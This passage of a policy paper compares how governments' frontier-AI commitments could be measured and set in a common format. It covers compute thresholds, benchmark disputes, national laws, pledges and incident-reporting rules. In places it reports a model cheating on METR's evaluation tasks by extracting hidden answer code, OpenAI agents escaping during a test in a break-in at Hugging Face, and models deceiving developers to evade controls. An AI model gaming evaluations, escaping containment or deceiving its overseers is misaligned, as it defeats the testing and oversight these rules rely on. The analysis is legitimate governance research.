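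Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the compute used by the largest models at five times a year since 2020. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more models every year, even as the models just below it become more capable and more dangerous. A government could report this wider coverage without having changed its rule.

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model uses while it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none counts inference. It also cites research on how a developer can obtain a frontier model while staying under a threshold, for instance by further training a smaller model or giving a model more time to reason. Further training of this kind typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance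 of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes a critic, Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Officials can revise the threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a panel of experts do so regularly, using evaluations. This may work only up to a point, because a threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model would eventually cover computers too small and numerous to monitor. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, where a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and control through compute would probably become infeasible.

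Two states that both write "10²⁶ FLOP" into their commitments may have promised different things. If one revises the number every year and the other keeps it fixed, the commitments will look identical at first, but their numbers could differ tenfold within a year or two.

### Tested capability

Compute matters mainly as a rough guide to ability, so measuring ability directly seems better. A capability threshold still covers equally capable models when training them takes less compute. But it requires everyone to agree on how capable a given model is, and in 2026 evaluators twice gave one model very different scores.

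ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the software that presents the games to the model and passes back its moves. That harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The best score was 99.9 percent with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

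The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on the reasoning setting. On the OpenAI-style harness, it scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off. Training compute was the same throughout.

ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares companies' models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker intended. A regulator who worries about misuse would probably want the higher figure, because a criminal or a company would use the better tools too. But the best available tools keep changing. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had already reported that result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that specifies an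 official harness is easier to apply, but it understates what models can do.

People confuse test conditions even when the testers label them. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Two governments that exchange test scores could easily make the same mistake, and would have less reason than a news outlet to admit it.

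The other case also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

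METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, but the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three robust.

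The choice changes Sol's rank as well as its score. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while at 270 hours it would be well ahead of both. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. For a safety threshold, the opposite rule may make more sense, since finding and exploiting flaws in a test is close to what a hacker does. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so two institutes might get different results even if they used the same scoring rule.

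Two states could reduce these differences by agreeing on a harness, a budget and a rule for handling cheating. They would then be negotiating much more than the form of their commitments, and would have to renegotiate whenever the test became too easy.

### Models, developers and money

Counting the models or developers that a commitment covers avoids these technical disputes, but it requires deciding what counts as one model. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. Epoch AI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in mid-November, according to its *Our latest work*. A government that counts each version separately could report twice as many tests as it would if it counted each family once.

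Developers are easier to count, but they differ so much that the count is not very informative. A state that tests both of its two frontier companies has complete coverage, while a state that tests eight of its ten has done more work but left a larger gap. If the two untested companies are the most advanced in the world, the state's commitment may be close to worthless to other countries, and a coverage figure of 80% would hide that.

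Public spending on testing is an imperfect measure of a government's effort, although it is measured in a common unit and reflects what the state itself gives up. A strict rule costs the treasury almost nothing if the government makes developers pay for outside tests. Salaries and computing costs also differ between countries, and some of the relevant work may be funded from secret military budgets.

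Spending more on a test also does not mean that a government learns more from it. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra scored 62.7 percent in a run that cost about $26,000 and 99.9 percent in one that cost about $19,000. The most expensive run cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2 percent. A state that reported only its spending would get the most credit for that run, even though it badly understated what the model could do.

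### Experts' scores

Experts could instead weigh many kinds of evidence together and give each state a score. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) attempts something similar. It assesses 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil, on how prepared they are to govern frontier AI. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published the report in November. The writing group came mostly from Chinese research institutes, and a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the wider programme.

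The assessment has six dimensions:

- laws, regulators and other institutions
- technical safety, including research and testing
- checks on compliance, including disclosure and incident reporting
- monitoring risks, issuing warnings and handling incidents
- accountability, including legal responsibility, supply chains and open models
- international cooperation, training and public awareness

These break down into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. Researchers looked for public evidence up to the end of August 2026. For each indicator, they then placed a country in one of five tiers, S (the highest), A, B, C or D, according to which key facts they had found rather than by adding up points. To reach tier A for incident reporting, for example, a country needs an official reporting channel, a formal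 duty to report and a public record of the authorities dealing with an actual incident since 2024.

Only 6 of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers for incident reporting, and 10 did so for disclosure, which covers transparency reports and records of safety commitments. For institutions, 51 percent of the assessments fell in the top two tiers, compared with 34 percent for technical safety and evaluation and 27 percent for accountability. Setting up a coordinating body seems to be easier than testing models or assigning responsibility for them.

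The experts used their judgement to choose the questions and set the conditions for each tier. After that, an outsider could repeat most of the exercise, which is a considerable advantage over asking a panel for its impressions. The result is good comparability of description, because all 24 governments were measured against the same list. The comparison deliberately includes no total for any country, and readers are told not to treat the findings as a ranking.

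That restraint seems justified, given what the tiers leave out. The researchers excluded military uses of AI. They recorded whether a government has a dedicated budget, but not whether it is one million dollars or one billion. A legal duty to assess systems before deployment counts as a "yes" whether it applies to hundreds of systems or almost none. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a state that is secretive or has poor official websites may look less prepared than it is.

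Some of the conditions would also be unsuitable for judging a government's commitments. A country can reach tier A for adversarial testing if its companies publish enough test results, even if the government has required nothing. The top tier for laws requires the authorities to have penalised or banned a specific AI product, or taken a similar decision against one, so a country whose companies obeyed every rule could not reach it. These conditions are reasonable for the World Internet Conference's purpose, which was to describe a country's overall readiness, including what its businesses and researchers do. They would need changing before anyone used the tiers to judge which government had promised more.

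### States A and B

An invented example shows how much a comparison depends on the measure used. State A requires an outside body to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before the developer releases it. State B requires testing before a developer's own staff may use a model whose time horizon exceeds 24 hours, but lets the developer run the test. To keep everything else equal, suppose both states have the same five models.

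| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Time horizon | Use | Tested under A's rule | Tested under B's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30 hours | Released | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 hours | Released | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6 hours | Released | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 26 hours | Internal only | No | Yes |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10 hours | Released | No | No |

State A leads State B by three to two on the number of models tested. If State A's AI safety institute runs the tests at, say, $2 million each, it also leads on public spending, with $6 million to State B's zero. Its tests are also independent.

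If capability is what matters, State B has the stronger rule. It covers both models with long time horizons, while State A's rule misses Model 4, which its developer built cheaply and never released. State B's rule also takes effect earlier. Under State A's rule, a company could use Model 1 internally for months before anyone outside examined it. Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

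The comparison shifts further in State B's favor over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then in two years a developer could match Model 1 with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only State B's rule would apply to the new model.

However, State B's lead depends on how its officials score the tests. Suppose Model 4 cheats on some runs, and its horizon is 26 hours if evaluators leave those runs out but only 12 if they count them as failures. If State B counted them as failures, it would exempt Model 4 and halve the number of models its commitment covers, without changing the commitment's wording. The rule is also circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. If those preliminary tests count, State B has tested all five models and also leads on the number of models tested.

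Two commitments are easier to compare when one contains the whole of the other. Suppose State C has its institute test every model above either threshold before any internal use. It would test Models 1 to 4, spend more than State A, act as early as State B and use an independent tester. State C has promised more than either of the others by every measure used here, so nobody has to choose between the measures to rank it first. Governments that write their own commitments to suit their laws will probably not produce many such pairs.

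### Whether rough equivalence is enough

Defenders of pledge and review could reply that states do not need a ranking. Reciprocity means answering another state's restraint with restraint and its breach with withdrawal or a penalty. To do this, a government needs to know whether its partner is making a roughly equal effort and whether the partner has stopped. It may be impossible to say whether State A or State B has promised more, but both have clearly promised more than a state that has only published a list of principles. Broad tiers like those of the World Internet Conference could be enough to show that difference.

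METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol gives this reply some support. Although METR could not settle on a time horizon, it concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So a rough judgement can be possible when a precise one isn't, provided it draws on several kinds of evidence. Economists who compare climate pledges have given similar advice.

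Unlike METR, governments have commitments of their own to defend, and each can choose the measure that makes its own look best. State A would point to its independent testers, and State B to the models that State A leaves out. Each might sincerely believe that it was doing more than its share and that the other owed it a concession. They could limit this by agreeing on a few measures in advance, which would take some bargaining, but probably less than negotiating the commitments themselves.

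Two commitments that are roughly equivalent when governments announce them will also diverge if one uses a fixed compute threshold and the other a capability threshold. By Epoch AI's best guess, the gap would reach a factor of ten in a year. A five-year cycle like the Paris climate agreement's would be far too slow to catch this.

How rough an equivalence a government will accept depends on how much it could lose if the two commitments turn out not to be equivalent. If a partner's duty to report incidents is somewhat weaker than its own, it loses some information. If it halts development of a powerful model while a rival's supposedly equivalent limit allows a similar one, it may lose a military or commercial lead that it cannot recover. Governments are therefore likely to accept rough equivalence for reporting and perhaps for testing, and least likely to accept it for limits on development.

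## A common format for commitments, tried on existing national rules

Governments that cannot agree whose commitment is stricter can still describe their commitments in the same terms. They would need a list of questions that every government must answer about its commitment, like the seven headings under the Paris climate agreement. Nobody has agreed on such a list for AI, but several countries have laws or pledges detailed enough to test one.

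*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a related scheme for emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan with a public registry, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The plans would be dated and follow a standard form so that others could compare them. Mengesha takes the idea partly from nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, and partly from the International Health Regulations, which require states to report health emergencies within fixed times. AI is harder to standardise because its harms cross categories. For instance, a cyberattack might disable the safety procedures of a biology laboratory.

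### Ten fields

| Field | What a state would enter | Why other states need it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The state, its companies or both | A state can keep its promise while its companies break theirs |
| Which models | The threshold, and who can change it | Two states may both write "frontier models" and mean different ones |
| What they must do | Test, report, secure, pause | Nobody can check a promise to be "responsible" |
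| What triggers the duty | Training, internal use, release, an update or an incident | A test before release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use |
| By when | A starting date, and hours or days for each step | A promise without a date is never late |
| What evidence it produces | Reports and test results, and who may see them | Other states would otherwise have only the government's word |
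| Who checks | A regulator, an auditor or the company itself | A developer has reasons to go easy on its own model |
| What follows a breach | Fines, orders, suspension or nothing | The answer indicates how much it costs to ignore the duty |
| Exceptions | Military use, internal use, open weights | The exempt models may be the most dangerous ones |
| Conditions on others | What other states must do for the duty to continue | Partners need to know what would end the commitment |

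The format needs separate fields for which models a law covers and what triggers its requirements, because a law may cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but require nothing until the developer releases one.

The models a government exempts could pose most of the risk. It may exempt military models, which are probably the ones its rivals fear most. It may exempt models that companies use only internally, although these are sometimes their most capable. Or it may exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot take back once people have copied them.

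The last field is almost empty for existing laws, but companies have begun to use it. Mengesha notes that, under Anthropic's approach, a developer may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. A government might want a similar clause, and its partners would want to read it before relying on the commitment.

States should also have to write "none" where they have nothing to enter. The climate rules require much of their information only "as applicable". In an AI commitment, a blank under "exceptions" could mean that a government has no exceptions, that it has not decided, or that it has some it would rather not disclose.

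### Binding rules in four jurisdictions

The European Union, California, South Korea and China all have binding rules that could go into this format. New York's law has nearly the same text as California's, so the table shows only where New York's differs.

| Field | European Union | California (New York where different) | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | AI businesses serving the Korean market | Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public |
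| Which models | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | From 10²⁶ FLOP | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| What they must do | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents | Register and pass a security assessment |
| Trigger | Reaching the threshold, release, major update, incident | Release, major update, incident | Reaching the threshold | Launch of a public service |
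| By when | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 (1 January 2027) | 22 January 2026 | August 2023 |
| Evidence | Safety documents for the EU's AI Office | Public framework and model reports; summaries of internal risks for the state | Results sent to the science ministry | Filings with the regulator |
| Who checks | The AI Office | State officials | The science ministry | The Cyberspace Administration |
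| Breach | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation (up to $3 million for repeats) | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | Orders to correct or suspend the service; penalties under other laws |
| Exceptions | Military and national security uses | Risks from lawful federal activity | Defence and national security uses | Services closed to the public |
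| Conditions on others | None | None, but an equivalent federal rule can replace state incident reporting | None | None |

The European rules combine a binding law with a voluntary code. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and carry out the duties in the table, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills in the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that do not sign the code must show in another way that they meet the same duties. The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, adds that the Commission could demand information, examine models and order recalls from 2 August 2026.

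According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories of the Code must go through its risk process before releasing a model in the EU or significantly updating one. Open weights do not exempt them. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists an exception to the documentation duties for free open-source models, but none to the duties on evaluation, risk assessment or incident reporting.

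Because the thresholds differ, a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to follow the full European process, while California and South Korea would not count the same model as a frontier model. California also distinguishes developers by revenue, so a small company with a very capable model would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. The AI Act has no such revenue test for models with systemic risk.

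Maximum penalties differ even more. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion, California up to $1 million per violation and South Korea up to about $20,000. South Korea has also said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. However, a regulator that regularly imposes small fines might influence companies more than one that never uses its power to impose large ones.

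China and Europe could both truthfully enter "assessment before release" in the field for what companies must do, but their assessments differ in what they test. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes China's Interim Measures of 2023, under which companies must pass a security assessment before they launch a public service. To pass, a company has to show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A European evaluation mainly checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon, carry out a major cyberattack, manipulate people or escape human control. A reader who compared only the entries in this field would wrongly conclude that the two governments had made the same commitment.

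China addresses catastrophic risks mostly in non-binding documents. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Guidelines from the same month sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. A recommended national standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unreliable service, and gives criteria for testing. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on these documents by requiring tests for catastrophic risk. Until regulators do so, China could enter the Framework in the common format as a statement of policy but not as a duty.

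The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) treats differences in national priorities as an obstacle to cooperation. The format would make these differences visible, though it could not remove them, if it required each government to name the risks it tests for. The "What they must do" field should therefore have two parts, one for the action and one for the risk it addresses.

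### Voluntary pledges

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them only if their developers agree. The American federal government also relies on voluntary commitments. Companies have made two large sets of pledges, one in China and one at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| Field | White House accord | British testing | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments |
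|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Six companies | Companies that agree to it | 17 companies in 2024, more in 2025 | 20 companies |
| Which models | "Frontier" models, without a threshold | Those the parties agree on | AI models and services | Frontier models |
| What they must do | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Give the institute access | Test for safety, fix weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure | Assess risks and set limits on them |
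| Trigger | Training and deployment | Often a coming release | Public release, then continuous testing | A limit the company sets |
| By when | No date | No general deadline | No common date | February 2025 for publishing a framework |
| Evidence | Reports to the board | Test results, some of them public | Some disclosure to government and the public | A public safety framework |
| Who checks | The company and an auditor | The institute | Mainly the company | Mainly the company |
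| Breach | Nothing | Nothing | No set penalty | No set penalty |
| Exceptions | None stated | Depend on the agreement | None for open-source models | Sensitive information may stay private |
| Conditions on others | None | None | None | None |

President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of the wording. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and make sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and an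 independent board committee should receive the reports.

A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States criticizes the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and the word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly and develop standards. The article argues that this language is unfalsifiable. That may be slightly too strong, because the pact also says the companies "are committed to doing this". But it gives no date, so a company that has not hired an auditor can always say it is still looking for one.

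The outside audit is still a substantial promise, and it goes further than much existing law. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. But a foreign government would have trouble using the results. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could produce audits that nobody can compare. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

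Britain's column lists few duties, but it is the only one of the four in which a government does the work itself. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise when leaders met on 9 November 2026 to launch the Paris Declaration on AI. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain could commit to a certain number of tests a year, but it could not guarantee them without a law giving the institute access to models.

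### Reporting serious incidents

Incident reporting ought to be among the easier duties to compare, since it has a recipient and a deadline.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, signatories of the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU, other developers | The same | "Without undue delay" |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
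| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An authority able to respond, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
| China, serious cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace or security authorities | 4 hours for most network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| South Korea | None named for individual incidents | None in the Act |
| Britain | No recipient specific to AI | None specific to AI |
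| White House accord | The company's board committee | None |

The European deadlines come from the voluntary Code. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the law behind the Code, requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and a developer that has not signed could argue that three weeks was not an undue delay in a complicated case. The Commission would have to dispute such arguments individually. An EU entry that gave only "2 to 15 days" would present the signatories' practice as a legal duty for all developers.

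Signatories to the Code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the 15 days begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A slow investigation could delay that start by months, so the Code also requires signatories to look for incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes how they must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems. After the initial report, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving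 the incident.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. California requires a report in four situations. In the first, someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. In the third, a developer loses control of a model, which then causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Applying both sets of rules to the same invented incidents gives quite different results.

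| Incident | EU, under the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights without injuring anyone | Report within 5 days | No report |
| A model causes a serious, irreversible power failure with no injuries and $200 million in damage | Report within 2 days | No report, unless the model also deceived its developer |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes one death | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
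| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but causes no harm | Probably no report | Report within 15 days if the risk of catastrophe has materially increased |

California's rule is narrower than the European rule on the theft of weights, although stolen weights might cause deaths years later. It is broader on deception, where the European rule mostly applies only after harm occurs. New York would probably classify the incidents as California does and allow three days to report them. Its law has the shortest deadline of the three for a death without continuing danger, but it would not require reports of the theft or the power failure, which a European regulator would receive within a week.

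The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to classify under California's definition. As far as is publicly known, it injured nobody, and any damage was presumably far below $1 billion. A report would therefore be compulsory only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a better fit.

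China's deadlines are the shortest, but they come from general cybersecurity rules, not a law on frontier models. The rules would probably cover a hacked data centre if the damage were serious enough, but a chatbot that gave someone instructions for making a pathogen might not count as a cybersecurity incident. South Korea requires developers above its threshold to have a system for monitoring and handling incidents and to send the ministry the results of their safety work, so officials may learn of an incident only when they read those results.

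Regulators are trying to bring some of the definitions closer together. In draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, a separate category from frontier models, the European Commission (2025) aims to align incident monitoring with a reporting framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Commission has also clarified that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Other governments could easily copy that rule, since a company that expects its report to be treated as an admission will interpret every definition as narrowly as it can.

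### A company's duty and a state's duty

All the reports in these tables go to domestic authorities or to a company's own board. None of the duties requires a government to pass a report on to a country outside its jurisdiction. If an American model damaged a Brazilian power grid, the developer might tell California and the European Commission everything, but neither would have to inform Brazil under these duties.

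Existing national rules leave the same gap throughout the format. Nearly all of them specify what a company must do but little of what the government must do, whereas an international commitment is a promise by a government. If the EU simply copied its AI Act into the ten fields, it would be promising that a law exists. Its partners would also want to know whether the AI Office will enforce the law, how many staff it has to do so, and whether it will share what it finds with them.

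Each commitment could have two entries under "who has the duty", one for companies and one for the government. South Korea might enter that companies must assess models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the ministry will examine each assessment within 60 days and publish a summary. Current Korean law does not include the ministry's part. Separate entries would also make responsibility clearer. If a company hid an assessment and the ministry fined it, the company would have broken the law, but South Korea would have kept its commitment.

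### What counts as the American commitment

In the United States, the federal government speaks for the country abroad, but the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation as of December 2026. A federal official filling in the format would have the accord and a June 2026 executive order to list. Under the order, officials are to develop a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which would identify the "covered frontier models" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

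Foreign governments reading such an entry could not learn which models the commitment covered. Americans outside the government have much the same problem. In August, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy of the federal rules. In September, a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed it to write legislation. The government may have good reason to keep the tests secret, since a published test could show attackers what to practise. It is harder to see why it could not publish how many models are covered or who reviews them.

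Alternatively, the federal government could list California's and New York's laws as part of its commitment. This would fill most of the fields with public, binding rules, and many leading developers are based in California. But the federal government cannot promise that the states will keep these laws, and it has been trying to weaken some of them. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to his frontier AI bill, which would have required incident reports within 15 days. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other governments would reasonably hesitate to give Washington credit for the kind of laws it opposes.

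Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such state laws generally takes an act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would override them for developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its original version would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed making its requirements a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. OpenAI has suggested instead that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance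 of Frontier AI*.

A federal floor would suit the format well. The federal government could enter the floor as the national commitment and list stricter state laws as additions that might change. But American courts would then have to compare effort within a single country, by deciding which state laws were "more protective". The incident rules show how difficult that could be. A state law with a 72-hour deadline and a narrow definition of an incident would require faster reporting than a federal law with a 15-day deadline and a broad definition, but it would cover fewer incidents.

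For now, the most accurate American entry would list each rule on its own line and name who could end it. The White House accord would be listed as a pledge by six companies that any of them could abandon, and California's law as binding until the state legislature repealed it or Congress or a court overrode it. Military use would also need a line. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Neither the accord nor the state laws give foreign governments any information about that work.

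### Whether similar wording means similar duties

The Chinese companies' pledge and the Seoul commitments are the two sets of commitments most likely to match in this format. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the pledge in December 2024. A month later, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). He found that they strongly resemble each other and in places use identical language, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Both sets of companies promise to attack their own models to find severe dangers, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to organise themselves for safety.

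Singer also found differences in important fields. The Seoul commitments center on red lines, requiring each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. The Chinese pledge has no equivalent system, but it has more detailed requirements for securing data and critical infrastructure, and a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

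Suppose a developer finds before release that its model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have published a limit for this danger. If the model exceeds that limit and no safeguard reduces the risk enough, releasing the model would break the pledge. A signatory of the Chinese pledge must assess the model before release and take "timely measures for remediation". It might well hold the model back too. But if it released the model with a new filter, an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken any promise, because it had never stated a limit.

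The two pledges therefore match on testing but differ on what a company must do after a bad result. Chinese companies have since moved somewhat closer to the other pledge. An update in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that could stop further development or release. The framework includes thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

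Western developers usually put their red lines in frontier safety policies, which name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards a company will adopt at each. According to Zhang and colleagues, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. California, New York and the EU's Code now require large developers or signatories to write something similar. But a company that sets its own red lines can usually change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. The Seoul text had not changed, so a reader comparing only wording would have missed the revision.

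The Chinese pledge may also have more force than a similar Western one. Singer notes that a think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and that the same ministry guides the industry alliance behind it. Recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 led to a joint industry pledge and later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might sensibly treat the new pledge as advance notice of regulation. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

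## Deadlines, public reports and review

Governments that agreed on a format would still have to decide when each commitment is due, how a state may change it, who may read the reports and who reviews them. The Paris climate agreement gives states five years between pledges, which is a very long time for AI.

### How much changes between deadlines

One rough measure of AI progress is the time horizon of the best models, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. Suppose this length doubles every four months. It would then double six times in a two-year cycle and 15 times in a five-year cycle. If the best models could do a one-hour task when governments wrote their commitments, two years later they could do a 64-hour task, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. After five years, they could do a task of about 33,000 hours,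 or about 16 working years.

The rate is uncertain. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Task length doubles every | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times | About 1 million times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | About 33,000 times |
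| 7 months | 3 times | 11 times | About 380 times |

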